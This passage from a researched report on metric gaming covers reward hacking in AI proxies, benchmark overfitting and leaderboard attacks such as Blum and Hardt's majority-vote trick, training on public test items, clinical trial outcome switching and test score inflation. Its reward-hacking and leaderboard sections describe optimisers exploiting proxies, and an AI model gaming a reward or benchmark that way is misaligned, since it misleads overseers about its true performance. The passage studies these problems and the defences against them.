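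The two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy score while lowering the true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally, assuming finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend only on the current step. If the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that the system can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction, then an unhackable pair of rewards must either rank all those policies identically or include a reward that is the same for all of them. A metric that gives every policy the same score is useless, and one that ranks every policy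 correctly is about as hard to write as the goal itself. The result follows because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered, because those contain an open set too.

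The result is different when the system must choose from a finite list of policies. If at least two of them differ in how often they lead to each state and action, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But finding one requires knowledge of the true reward. For example, if cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, a count of clean rooms is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen, even though the two rooms are worth only 2.5 together.

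Under this definition, one misranked pair of policies makes a metric hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no one would ever find the policies. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising hand-built proxies produced reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For most practical purposes this definition is more useful, since a donor cares whether chasing the metric leaves people worse off than before.

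The strict result still matters for anyone who relies on careful wording. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking means limiting either the available policies or how hard anyone optimises. In the training scheme, a ban on dismissing trainees in the last month would limit the available policies, but not to a short list, because staff could still make small changes to whom they admit and encourage.

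### Using the same test set many times

A metric can also mislead when its only flaw is a limited sample. Suppose 50 AI systems are equally good, and each would answer 60% of all questions of some type correctly. Someone tests them on 500 such questions. Each score then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent normal draws lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the top system scores about 4.9 points too high. It appears to be at 65% and is no better than the others. A developer that privately tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best gets the same bonus.

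The calculation assumes the systems' errors are independent. Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions. If their scores correlate at 0.5, the excess falls to about 3.5 points. With 5,000 questions and independent errors, the excess would be about 1.6 points.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) bounds the error in benchmark scores when developers fix their systems before seeing any scores. With $k$ systems and $n$ questions, the probability that any score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For 50 systems and 500 questions, all scores lie within about 8.7 points of their true values with 95% probability. For 5,000 systems, the margin grows only to about 11 points.

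The danger grows when each new entry depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least half, and then submits the majority answer to each question. Each kept sheet contains a little information about the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines this information. With $k$ submissions scored on $n$ hidden answers, the leaderboard's error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas for entries fixed in advance it grows with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. In a simulated contest with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard, an ordinary leaderboard gave the attacker a strongly inflated score, though its answers to the other 8,000 questions were random guesses.

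Their remedy, the Ladder, limits how much teams can learn from each score. The organiser chooses a margin, say one percentage point, then computes each entry's error rate on the hidden answers. If the new rate beats the team's published best by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old figure. A team with a published error rate of 40% would see "40%" again after an entry with 39.4% errors, and "39%" after one with 38.6%. Since a team can improve by a full point at most 100 times, most replies contain no new information to exploit.

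With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error grows no faster than about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however the team chooses its entries. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 entries from a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and the rankings barely changed. Because little overfitting had occurred in that contest, the replay shows only that the Ladder does no harm when there is little overfitting. The evidence that it resists attack comes from the simulation.

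The version that keeps one record per team assumes nobody opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company with several research teams or brand names could break the assumption without intending to cheat.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a more general tool, Thresholdout, for analysts who want to check many findings against the same reserved data. The analyst works freely on a training set but can query the reserved "holdout" set only through the program, which does the following:

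1. It compares the average result on the training set with the average on the holdout set.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, such as one percentage point plus some random noise, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout result with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

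An analyst who claims 80% accuracy when the holdout figure is 70% would therefore get an answer near 70% and use up part of the budget. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

These guarantees require large test sets. By the constants in Dwork and colleagues' proof, a holdout set of about 69 million items is enough for 95% confidence that Thresholdout will answer 1,000 queries to within five points, with a budget of ten. For the Ladder, keeping total error to at most ten points over 50 entries takes roughly 37,000 items. Such proofs are conservative and smaller sets may work well in practice, but no theorem of this kind guarantees much for a test as short as Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks.

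Both methods also assume that the items are independent draws from one unchanging population and that participants cannot see the answers. They protect only the inference from a sample of questions to all questions of that type. If those questions are a poor proxy for the real goal, as in the teacher's case, even an accurate score on them will measure that goal poorly.

### Training on public test items

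When a benchmark's questions and answers are public, a developer can train on them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculated how many of a benchmark's component datasets a developer must train on to put a given model at the top. That number depends heavily on the formula that combines the results.

They compared four formulas. The arithmetic mean and the median combine a model's own scores. The mean win rate takes, for each dataset, the share of models that a model equals or beats, and averages those shares. Under pairwise majority, the winner must equal or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets. The researchers applied all four to published results from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. For the median model, the number of datasets required was:

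| Formula | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean is vulnerable because large gains on a few datasets can offset a deficit on all the others. A model that trails by an average of 10 points across 57 subjects needs to gain 570 points in total to catch up, and it can do so if training raises its score from 60% to 100% on 15 subjects. Under the mean win rate, a model that is already narrowly first on a subject gains nothing from a perfect score there, so the developer has to overtake rivals across most of the benchmark.

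Finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, since Gordienko and colleagues computed exact answers for both benchmarks with standard software.

These numbers hold only if training raises a model to a perfect score on every chosen dataset and leaves its other scores unchanged. Real training may achieve less or lower other scores, and the developer would then need more datasets. It may also improve performance on related tasks, and fewer would then be enough. Models already close to the top are more worrying than the median model because they need fewer datasets to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place under the mean by training on five subjects or fewer, though with only 22 models, the 95% interval for that share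 is 0% to 32%.

Mean win rate, the formula most robust to gaming, can still allow benchmark drift. A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are on the list, so it can fall when strong models join it, even if the model, the questions and the formula stay the same. Partly for this reason, HELM, the Stanford project whose MMLU results the researchers used, moved to mean scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025.

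### Publishing the rule but not the items

Keeping the items private removes the easiest way to train on them, and the test's definition can still be public. The College Board publishes what the SAT (the American university admissions test) measures and how it works, but withholds the questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends this arrangement for AI, with private "content" and public "design".

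Their boundary between content and design is blurred. They class the formula for combining scores as content, which they would keep private, but also include scoring criteria among the parts of the design that should be open. If a fixed metric's calculation method is private, the owner can change the method and keep the metric's name, and outsiders have no document to compare with the new results. Keeping only the test items private avoids this problem.

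Even then, tests stay secret for less time with AI systems than with students. A student may remember a few SAT questions, but testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to the developer's servers. The company can store them there, so a private test may no longer be private after its first use.

Private items also make outside checking harder. Buchanan and colleagues found the 28 defective tasks in Terminal-Bench by inspecting them, which nobody outside the owner's organisation could have done with a sealed test. Outsiders can compare the scores with those on a second test that carries no reward, but they could not tell from a gap whether the hidden items were faulty or the developer had gamed them. Truong and colleagues also warn of conflicts of interest when a company builds a private benchmark and sells services to the developers it ranks. An independent auditor with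 access to the items could help with both problems, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditor. The case for the hybrid rests on theory and five case studies, not on a measured reduction in gaming.

An owner can also hide how much each part of the score counts. Truong and colleagues summarise a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) in which the owner announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two tasks, each unit earns a point, and a coin toss decides which task counts. Putting all 10 units into one task earns either 10 points or 0, an average of 5, while splitting them evenly always earns 5. An agent that dislikes risk will therefore split its effort, but one that doesn't may put it all into one task.

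Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that such a lottery can beat the best transparent scheme when the agent is risk-averse and knows more than the owner about which task it finds easier. A large developer may not be risk-averse if it can enter many models and needs only one to win. Random weights also do not help against a trick that raises both scores at once. If the agent can raise its score only by doing better work, secrecy makes it harder for the agent to know what to improve. The lottery is compatible with a fixed definition because the owner can publish both sets of weights and the odds in advance, then reveal the draw afterwards.

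### Revising the metric after each adaptation

The alternative to defending a fixed metric is to revise it every time the evaluated parties adapt. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, model this cycle. Their main example is a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. Applicants change their behaviour to get a better prediction, the bank fits a new rule to the new data, and the applicants respond again. If $\theta_t$ is the rule in round $t$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ is the data that result from using it, the next rule is

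$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. In other words, the bank picks the rule that would have worked best on the data produced under the last one.

The cycle converges to a single stable rule under three conditions. First, the loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some positive amount $\gamma$. Second, it must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. Third, a change in the rule must shift the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of that change, with $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1, so the distance shrinks toward zero. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work,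 gives the same conditions and notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of them fails.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which repeatedly refitting a rule never settles. The rule is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if that number is at least one half and 1 otherwise. An owner who keeps fitting the rule to the latest outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. Pass marks risk a similarly abrupt reaction, because moving one slightly can change the behaviour of everyone near it.

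A stable rule need not be the best one either. In another of their examples, the prediction itself changes the odds of the outcome. With a base effect of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, repeated revision settles at a rule of 0.25, but the rule with the lowest loss, after accounting for its own effect on the outcome, is 0.33. The gap is small when the feedback is weak.

The model makes two assumptions that real metrics may not meet. The first is that the same rule always produces the same response. People and AI developers learn new ways to respond, so a rule reintroduced after five years may produce a different response. The second is that the owner eventually sees the true outcome, as a bank does when a borrower defaults. In the case of the agent with 10 units of effort, the owner sees only the score. An owner who could observe the value would reward that instead.

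Gaming can continue even after a model's predictions stabilize. In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, every applicant shifts each adjustable feature by the same amount and then repays or defaults as before. The bank can learn to allow for the shift, and its predictions stabilize, but applicants still bear the burden of making it. Each revision of the scoring rule may also give the same applicant a different score, so comparing scores from one year to the next requires linking the old and new rules every time.

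## Planned and reported outcomes in published research

Medical researchers have compared the measures registered at the start of a study with those in the final report, which aid donors have not done. Investigators post their plans in public registries before a clinical trial begins, and other teams have since checked thousands of papers against those plans. The results show directly how often investigators registered one measure and reported another.

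### What a registry entry fixes

A trial's *primary outcome* is the measure its investigators say they will use to judge the treatment. Its *secondary outcomes* are the other outcomes they plan to report. Two large public registries, ClinicalTrials.gov and ISRCTN, opened in 2000, according to the systematic review *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023). In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring that a trial be registered before it starts for its paper to be considered. A registry entry serves much the same purpose as USAID's indicator reference sheet, but it is public and dated.

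A trial's registry entry names what the investigators will measure and when. In one case from the review, the registered primary outcome was "visual acuity" at 6 months, and the published one was the rate of short-sightedness over three years. Comparing the two documents shows that both the measure and the time point changed. But "visual acuity" could be reported as an average or as the share of patients who improved. Such details usually belong in the protocol (the full plan of the trial) or in a separate statistical analysis plan, which also covers the significance test and how the analysis handles patients who drop out. Without one of these documents, a registry entry fixes the measure but only part of how it is calculated.

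The missing details can determine the result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding, all of which would have fit an entry that listed only "bleeding". Depending on the definition, the odds of bleeding were 6% to 77% lower in one group than in the other, and the p-value ranged from 0.89 (no evidence of a difference) to below 0.001 (strong evidence).

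Choosing between outcomes gives investigators even more room. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its investigators measure 14 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. Half of those lucky differences favour the drug, so the chance of at least one apparent success is

$$1 - 0.975^{14} \approx 0.30.$$

It is 0.025 with a single outcome fixed in advance. Outcomes in real trials overlap, which lowers the first figure, but choosing an outcome after seeing the results still gives an advantage. AI developers have a similar advantage when they see their scores before deciding which benchmarks to report.

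*Outcome switching* means dropping, adding, promoting, demoting or redefining outcomes between a study's plan and its published paper. A declared switch is a revision, but an undeclared switch made once investigators know or expect the results has the same effect as reinterpretation, because readers assume the reported measure was the planned one.

### The COMPare project

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were listed endorsers of CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting trials. Under CONSORT, investigators should report every planned outcome and declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

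The researchers took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began, or from a later one with a log of changes. If they found neither, they used the last registry entry from before the start. One researcher then searched the paper and its appendices for each planned outcome, without requiring identical wording. A second checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. Assessing each trial took one to seven hours. The researchers counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's investigators had declared the change in the paper.

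Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy between planned and reported outcomes. Of 97 planned primary outcomes, 19 were missing from the papers and another four appeared only as secondary outcomes. Of 818 planned secondary outcomes, 367 were missing. The investigators also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, and declared only about one new outcome in seven.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported as primary | Planned secondary outcomes reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
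|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

The figures for *Annals* and the *BMJ* are based on very few trials, and one *BMJ* trial accounts for 21 of that journal's 25 undeclared outcomes. Papers in the *New England Journal* reported almost every planned primary outcome but left out more than half of the secondary ones, so a paper can follow its plan for the measure that gets the most attention without following it for the rest.

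These counts don't measure how often a switch made a treatment look better, which Goldacre and colleagues did not try to judge. Prieto and colleagues cite an earlier study of 180 trials in prominent journals that did examine the direction of the changes. Where p-values were available, 54 of 82 major discrepancies (66%) favoured a statistically significant result, and the other 28 did not.

### How editors and investigators reread the plans

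Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and only the *BMJ* formally corrected a trial's outcomes.

The editors of *Annals* objected that nobody can design a trial perfectly at the outset, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues, who had not objected to revision itself, replied that CONSORT allows investigators to change an outcome as long as they disclose the change in the paper.

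*Annals* also called registry entries outdated or vague and preferred to rely on protocols. But none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. When the researchers requested a protocol that a paper had described as available, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring researchers to provide protocols for publication with their trials. Lewis reported in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* that this followed the project's allegations, though the journal told reporters it had already planned the change.

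The *New England Journal* said that it had no space for every secondary outcome, yet papers across the five journals added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. It also said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan, though doing so can take up to seven hours.

The same journal gave reporters a list of supposed errors in the project's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. The trial's planned outcomes included the number of patients with no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The editors pointed to a table with results for "week 4", but those results were from the fourth week of the 12-week treatment. These expert readers mistook a different result for the planned outcome even though the plan defined it precisely.

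A better objection was that many of the switches made no difference to a trial's main conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues accept that not all switches would matter, but readers can't tell which ones do when the planned results are missing.

In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of investigators. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, said it had listed all its reported outcomes before "data lock and unblinding", the point at which investigators learn who received which treatment. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of choosing outcomes for their results, because nobody can see which outcomes favour the drug while the groups are still hidden. But outsiders have to trust that nobody looked early, and CONSORT requires investigators to declare any change made after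 the trial starts. The trial also had three conflicting lists of outcomes from about the same period, in two registries and a protocol, which would allow a team to cite whichever list best matched its paper.

Another team said an unpublished protocol contained the right primary outcome, although the registry entry gave a different one. The investigators in the *BMJ* trial with 21 undeclared outcomes objected to counting each time point as a separate outcome. Their objection to the total was reasonable, because a few questionnaires repeated over two years produce a long list. Investigators still need to fix the time points in advance, because a treatment may appear to work at three months but not at twelve.

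### Results with and without a prior plan

If registered plans stop investigators from choosing flattering outcomes, trials should report fewer successes once registration begins. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this decline in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

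Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to present those measures as the main result, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. The comparisons were no tougher in the later trials, since 64% used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Companies had sponsored or supplied drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials, which would normally make positive results more likely. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because a new drug can improve outcomes less when patients are already doing well. The Institute had also become more closely involved in running trials, and journals had tightened other reporting rules at about the same time. Kaplan and Irvin therefore make no causal claim.

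Their tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, so many of the investigators probably registered their trials when they were well under way. Registering that late could still have prevented a last-minute switch, but it did not fix the outcome before the trial began.

The type of outcome changed too. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which drugs can shift more easily than deaths or heart attacks. Only four of the later trials used such a measure as their primary outcome. When the trials are roughly sorted by outcome, the success rate among those measuring deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events still fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21. Easier outcomes before 2000 therefore don't explain most of the decline.

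Psychologists adopted the same remedy after their own scandal. *Study preregistration* recounts how Daryl Bem published experiments that appeared to show people sensing the future. His methods were similar to those used in much of psychology, so critics concluded that many other findings might be just as unreliable. In *preregistration*, researchers post their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. In a *registered report*, the journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

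Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of registered reports. They suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both.

Nobody assigned researchers to one format or the other. According to an earlier conference version, *Positive result rates in psychology*, the team found ordinary papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and took registered reports from a list kept by the Center for Open Science. Researchers may prefer a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis and want a negative answer to be publishable, so some of the gap may come from the questions they asked. Registered reports also both fix the plan and guarantee publication, and the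 comparison can't separate their effects.

A study of ordinary preregistration suggests that the guarantee may matter a great deal. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, it did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered studies. Two earlier comparisons that it summarises did find a lower share (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both counted registered reports among the preregistered studies. The 2024 study may also have found no such difference because many preregistrations are too loose to rule much out.

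### How often papers depart from their plans

The largest pooled estimate comes from *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, which combines earlier checks of several thousand studies, nearly all medical. Between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and between 50% and 75% had one in a secondary outcome. Results varied widely between checks, and a new check could be expected to find primary discrepancies in 10% to 68% of its studies.

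There is little sign that discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes are becoming less common. In 2015, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* found a median discrepancy rate of 31% for primary outcomes. Prieto and colleagues still put the rate at about one-third of trials in 2026, although their review was not systematic and relies on older studies. COMPare found a lower rate, with 19% of trials failing to report a primary outcome as planned, but it covered only 67 trials in five prominent journals, and the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 29%.

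The pooled estimate also combines disclosed changes with undisclosed ones. The reviewers wanted to count only undisclosed discrepancies, but 57 of the 89 articles they examined did not report whether investigators had disclosed the changes. The literature search ended in December 2019, so the estimate does not cover more recent papers.

Newer checks each cover one medical field. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) reported that the primary outcome differed from the registry in 8 of 45 trials (18%) and the secondary outcomes in 30 (67%). This was a lenient test because it used the final version of each registry entry, which investigators may have edited to match what they were about to publish.

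*Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Only 13 were registered before they began. Of those, only 4 registered a single primary outcome, kept it unchanged in the registry, and reported it as their only primary outcome.

*An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* (2026) examines 42 studies that track a measure before and after a health policy or treatment begins. Of these, 31 had at least one discrepancy in outcome reporting. The studies' investigators gave a reason for 56 of the 202 discrepant outcomes, or 28%.

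Disclosure is rarer still in psychology, at least among meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* reports on 100 meta-analyses with preregistered plans. The median plan covered 13 of 23 key decisions, which might include how to select studies. All 100 papers departed from their plans, with a median of nine departures, most of them undisclosed.

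By contrast, *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* found departures from the plan in only 29 of 129 reviews (22%) of a medical light therapy. Reviewers of light therapy may follow their plans more closely than psychologists do, but the gap between 22% and 100% probably also reflects how many decisions each team checked and what it counted as a departure.

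### What makes a plan binding

If investigators register "pain" as an outcome without naming a scale or a date, almost any later result about pain will match the plan. EASE's *B* (2017), a summary of research on cancer trials by Perlmutter and colleagues, notes that descriptions of primary outcomes in ClinicalTrials.gov are often of low quality, which makes changes harder to detect. A low discrepancy rate can mean that investigators followed their plans or that the plans were vague. A match is good evidence that they followed a plan only if the plan specifies the measure, instrument, time point and method of analysis.

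A precise plan helps only if outsiders can establish when the investigators wrote it. A public registry entry can settle a dispute about this, provided that the registry keeps older versions and there is only one plan, but a detailed protocol in a company's files can't, as the Gilead case shows. Readers should also compare the paper with the version registered before the study began. In the 2023 review, checks against the latest version tended to find fewer discrepancies in primary outcomes than checks against the original, although the difference could have been due to chance.

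Someone must compare the preregistered plan with the final paper, and reviewers often don't. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a 2026 study of sports science, cites an examination of 201 preregistered articles in *PLOS* journals. Only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration, and 10% discussed how it related to the final paper. In sports science, more than two-thirds of preregistered articles contained hypotheses that were not in the plan.

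Giving reviewers the plan may not be enough. The 2023 review mentions a trial that sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration and found no effect on discrepancies. *Discrepancy review* tested whether it was feasible to assign a specific reviewer to compare the plan with the paper, but a feasibility study can't show how many discrepancies this would prevent. Registered reports include this comparison by design, because the journal approves the plan before the results arrive. Nobody has yet varied precision, timing and checking separately, so their relative importance is still a matter of judgment.

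All this evidence concerns the people who report a number. A patient's blood pressure doesn't change because investigators have made it the primary outcome, but a school or company may change its behaviour when it learns which figure will be rewarded. Registration can reveal that investigators substituted a measure, but trials cannot show whether a fixed measure stays reliable when those being measured respond to it. The closest parallel is that investigators designing a trial can choose an outcome that is easy to improve and register it precisely. Later checks would then find that the paper matches the plan.

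## Public targets and tests that carried rewards

Schools, health ministries, ambulance services and carmakers respond to the measures governments apply to them. Researchers and auditors have checked several rewarded figures against other records, and the four best-documented cases each provide evidence about a different part of a metric definition: its content, data source, target or test conditions. In a fifth case, the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, the problem was with the organisation that calculated the figure. Nobody assigned these rewards at random, so every case has other possible explanations.

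### What the test contains: Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test called KIRIS and promised teachers money if their schools' results improved. The state measured results with an index that averaged pupils' scores across five subjects. Education Week (1994) reported that between 1993 and 1994 the index rose from 26.4 to 33.2 in grade 4 and from 27.9 to 38.4 in grade 12.

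Researchers used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of American pupils, to check whether children had learned that much more. Schools gain nothing from a high NAEP score. From 1992 to 1994, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP. Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher who studied the scores, told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus".

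The method works wherever two measures cover the same people, period and skill, and only one carries a reward. Because the scales differ, researchers divide each change in the average score by the standard deviation $s$, which describes how widely individual scores spread:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\Delta_R}{s_R} - \frac{\Delta_U}{s_U}$$

Here $\Delta_R$ is the change on the rewarded measure and $\Delta_U$ is the change on the unrewarded one. A positive gap means some of the gain did not carry over to the unrewarded measure.

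*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on NAEP with gains on the state test, which pupils had to pass to graduate and which affected their teachers' evaluations. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Pupils of colour gained up to 0.49 on the state test and 0.15 on NAEP. The state test gains were thus larger by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. In fourth-grade maths, the NAEP gains were large (0.25 to 0.43) and well above the national trend, so Texas pupils had made real progress, though the state test still exaggerated it.

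Pass rates are a poor substitute for this calculation. *Are Kentucky's KPREP tests starting to inflate*, from a Kentucky advocacy group, reports that the share of proficient readers rose from 8% to 33% on KIRIS and from 23% to 29% on NAEP over roughly the same years. Those figures point in the same direction as Koretz's, but the two tests set their pass marks at different levels, and a rise in a pass rate depends on how many pupils were just below the mark.

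Part of the gap could also reflect what the tests cover. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that scores should rise faster on a test matched to a state's curriculum than on a more general one. Koretz replied in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005) that this match does not prevent inflation. Suppose a curriculum contains 100 skills and the state test always covers the same 20. A pupil who has mastered 10 of those and 40 of the others scores 50%. If the teacher spends more time on the tested skills, the pupil might gain six of them and lose six of the others. The score rises to 80% on a test drawn entirely from the curriculum, but the pupil still knows only half of that curriculum. Effort has shifted between skills within one subject, much as Holmström and Milgrom modelled it shifting between tasks.

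Texas made such coaching easy because it published its questions after each sitting, and the next year's were very similar in format and content. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

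*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes this account and blames lax test security and cheating by educators, not the stakes. A comparison with NAEP can't settle that argument, because coaching and cheating would both produce a gap.

The second measure, NAEP, also has faults. The average NAEP reading score for Kentucky's fourth-graders rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but the share of pupils excluded from the test also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. Lauress Wise, a testing researcher, used the excluded pupils' state-test results to estimate how they would have scored. Education Week (1999) reported his conclusion that the rise was "clearly significant" even in the worst case. Kentucky's children were therefore reading better by 1998, though they had shown no such gain in the years when KIRIS scores first rose sharply.

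In *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min estimate the reliability of a state's two-year NAEP change at 0.49 for the years since 2009, which means that about half of the variation between states in these changes is sampling error. A slight dip like Kentucky's is best read as no clear change. NAEP itself can also drift, as a false drop in its 1986 reading scores showed.

*Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the testing profession, endorses the broader point that evidence gathered when little depends on a test does not validate it for holding schools to account. Piloting an indicator without rewards, as e-Pact suggested for aid programmes, can reveal ambiguous wording but won't show how people behave once money depends on the results.

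### Where the data come from: vaccination records

In 2000 GAVI, an alliance that finances vaccines in poorer countries, offered governments a fixed $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). "Three doses" is hard to reinterpret, and the scheme specified its data source, but that source was the administrative records of the same governments that would receive the money.

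Household surveys offered a second measure. Interviewers visit a sample of homes and look at each child's vaccination card, or ask the mother if there is no card. In *The Lancet* in 2008, Lim and colleagues used such surveys to estimate that countries in the scheme had immunised 7.4 million additional children, compared with 13.9 million in official reports. By their estimate, GAVI should have paid about $150 million but had paid $290 million.

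In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) looked for the same pattern in Africa by comparing DTP3 with the measles vaccine, for which GAVI made no such payment. If a ministry underestimates its country's number of infants, its coverage figures are too high for both vaccines, so an inflated figure for DTP3 alone suggests that the payment was the cause. They estimated that the payments led governments to overstate DTP3 coverage by about 5% across 41 countries.

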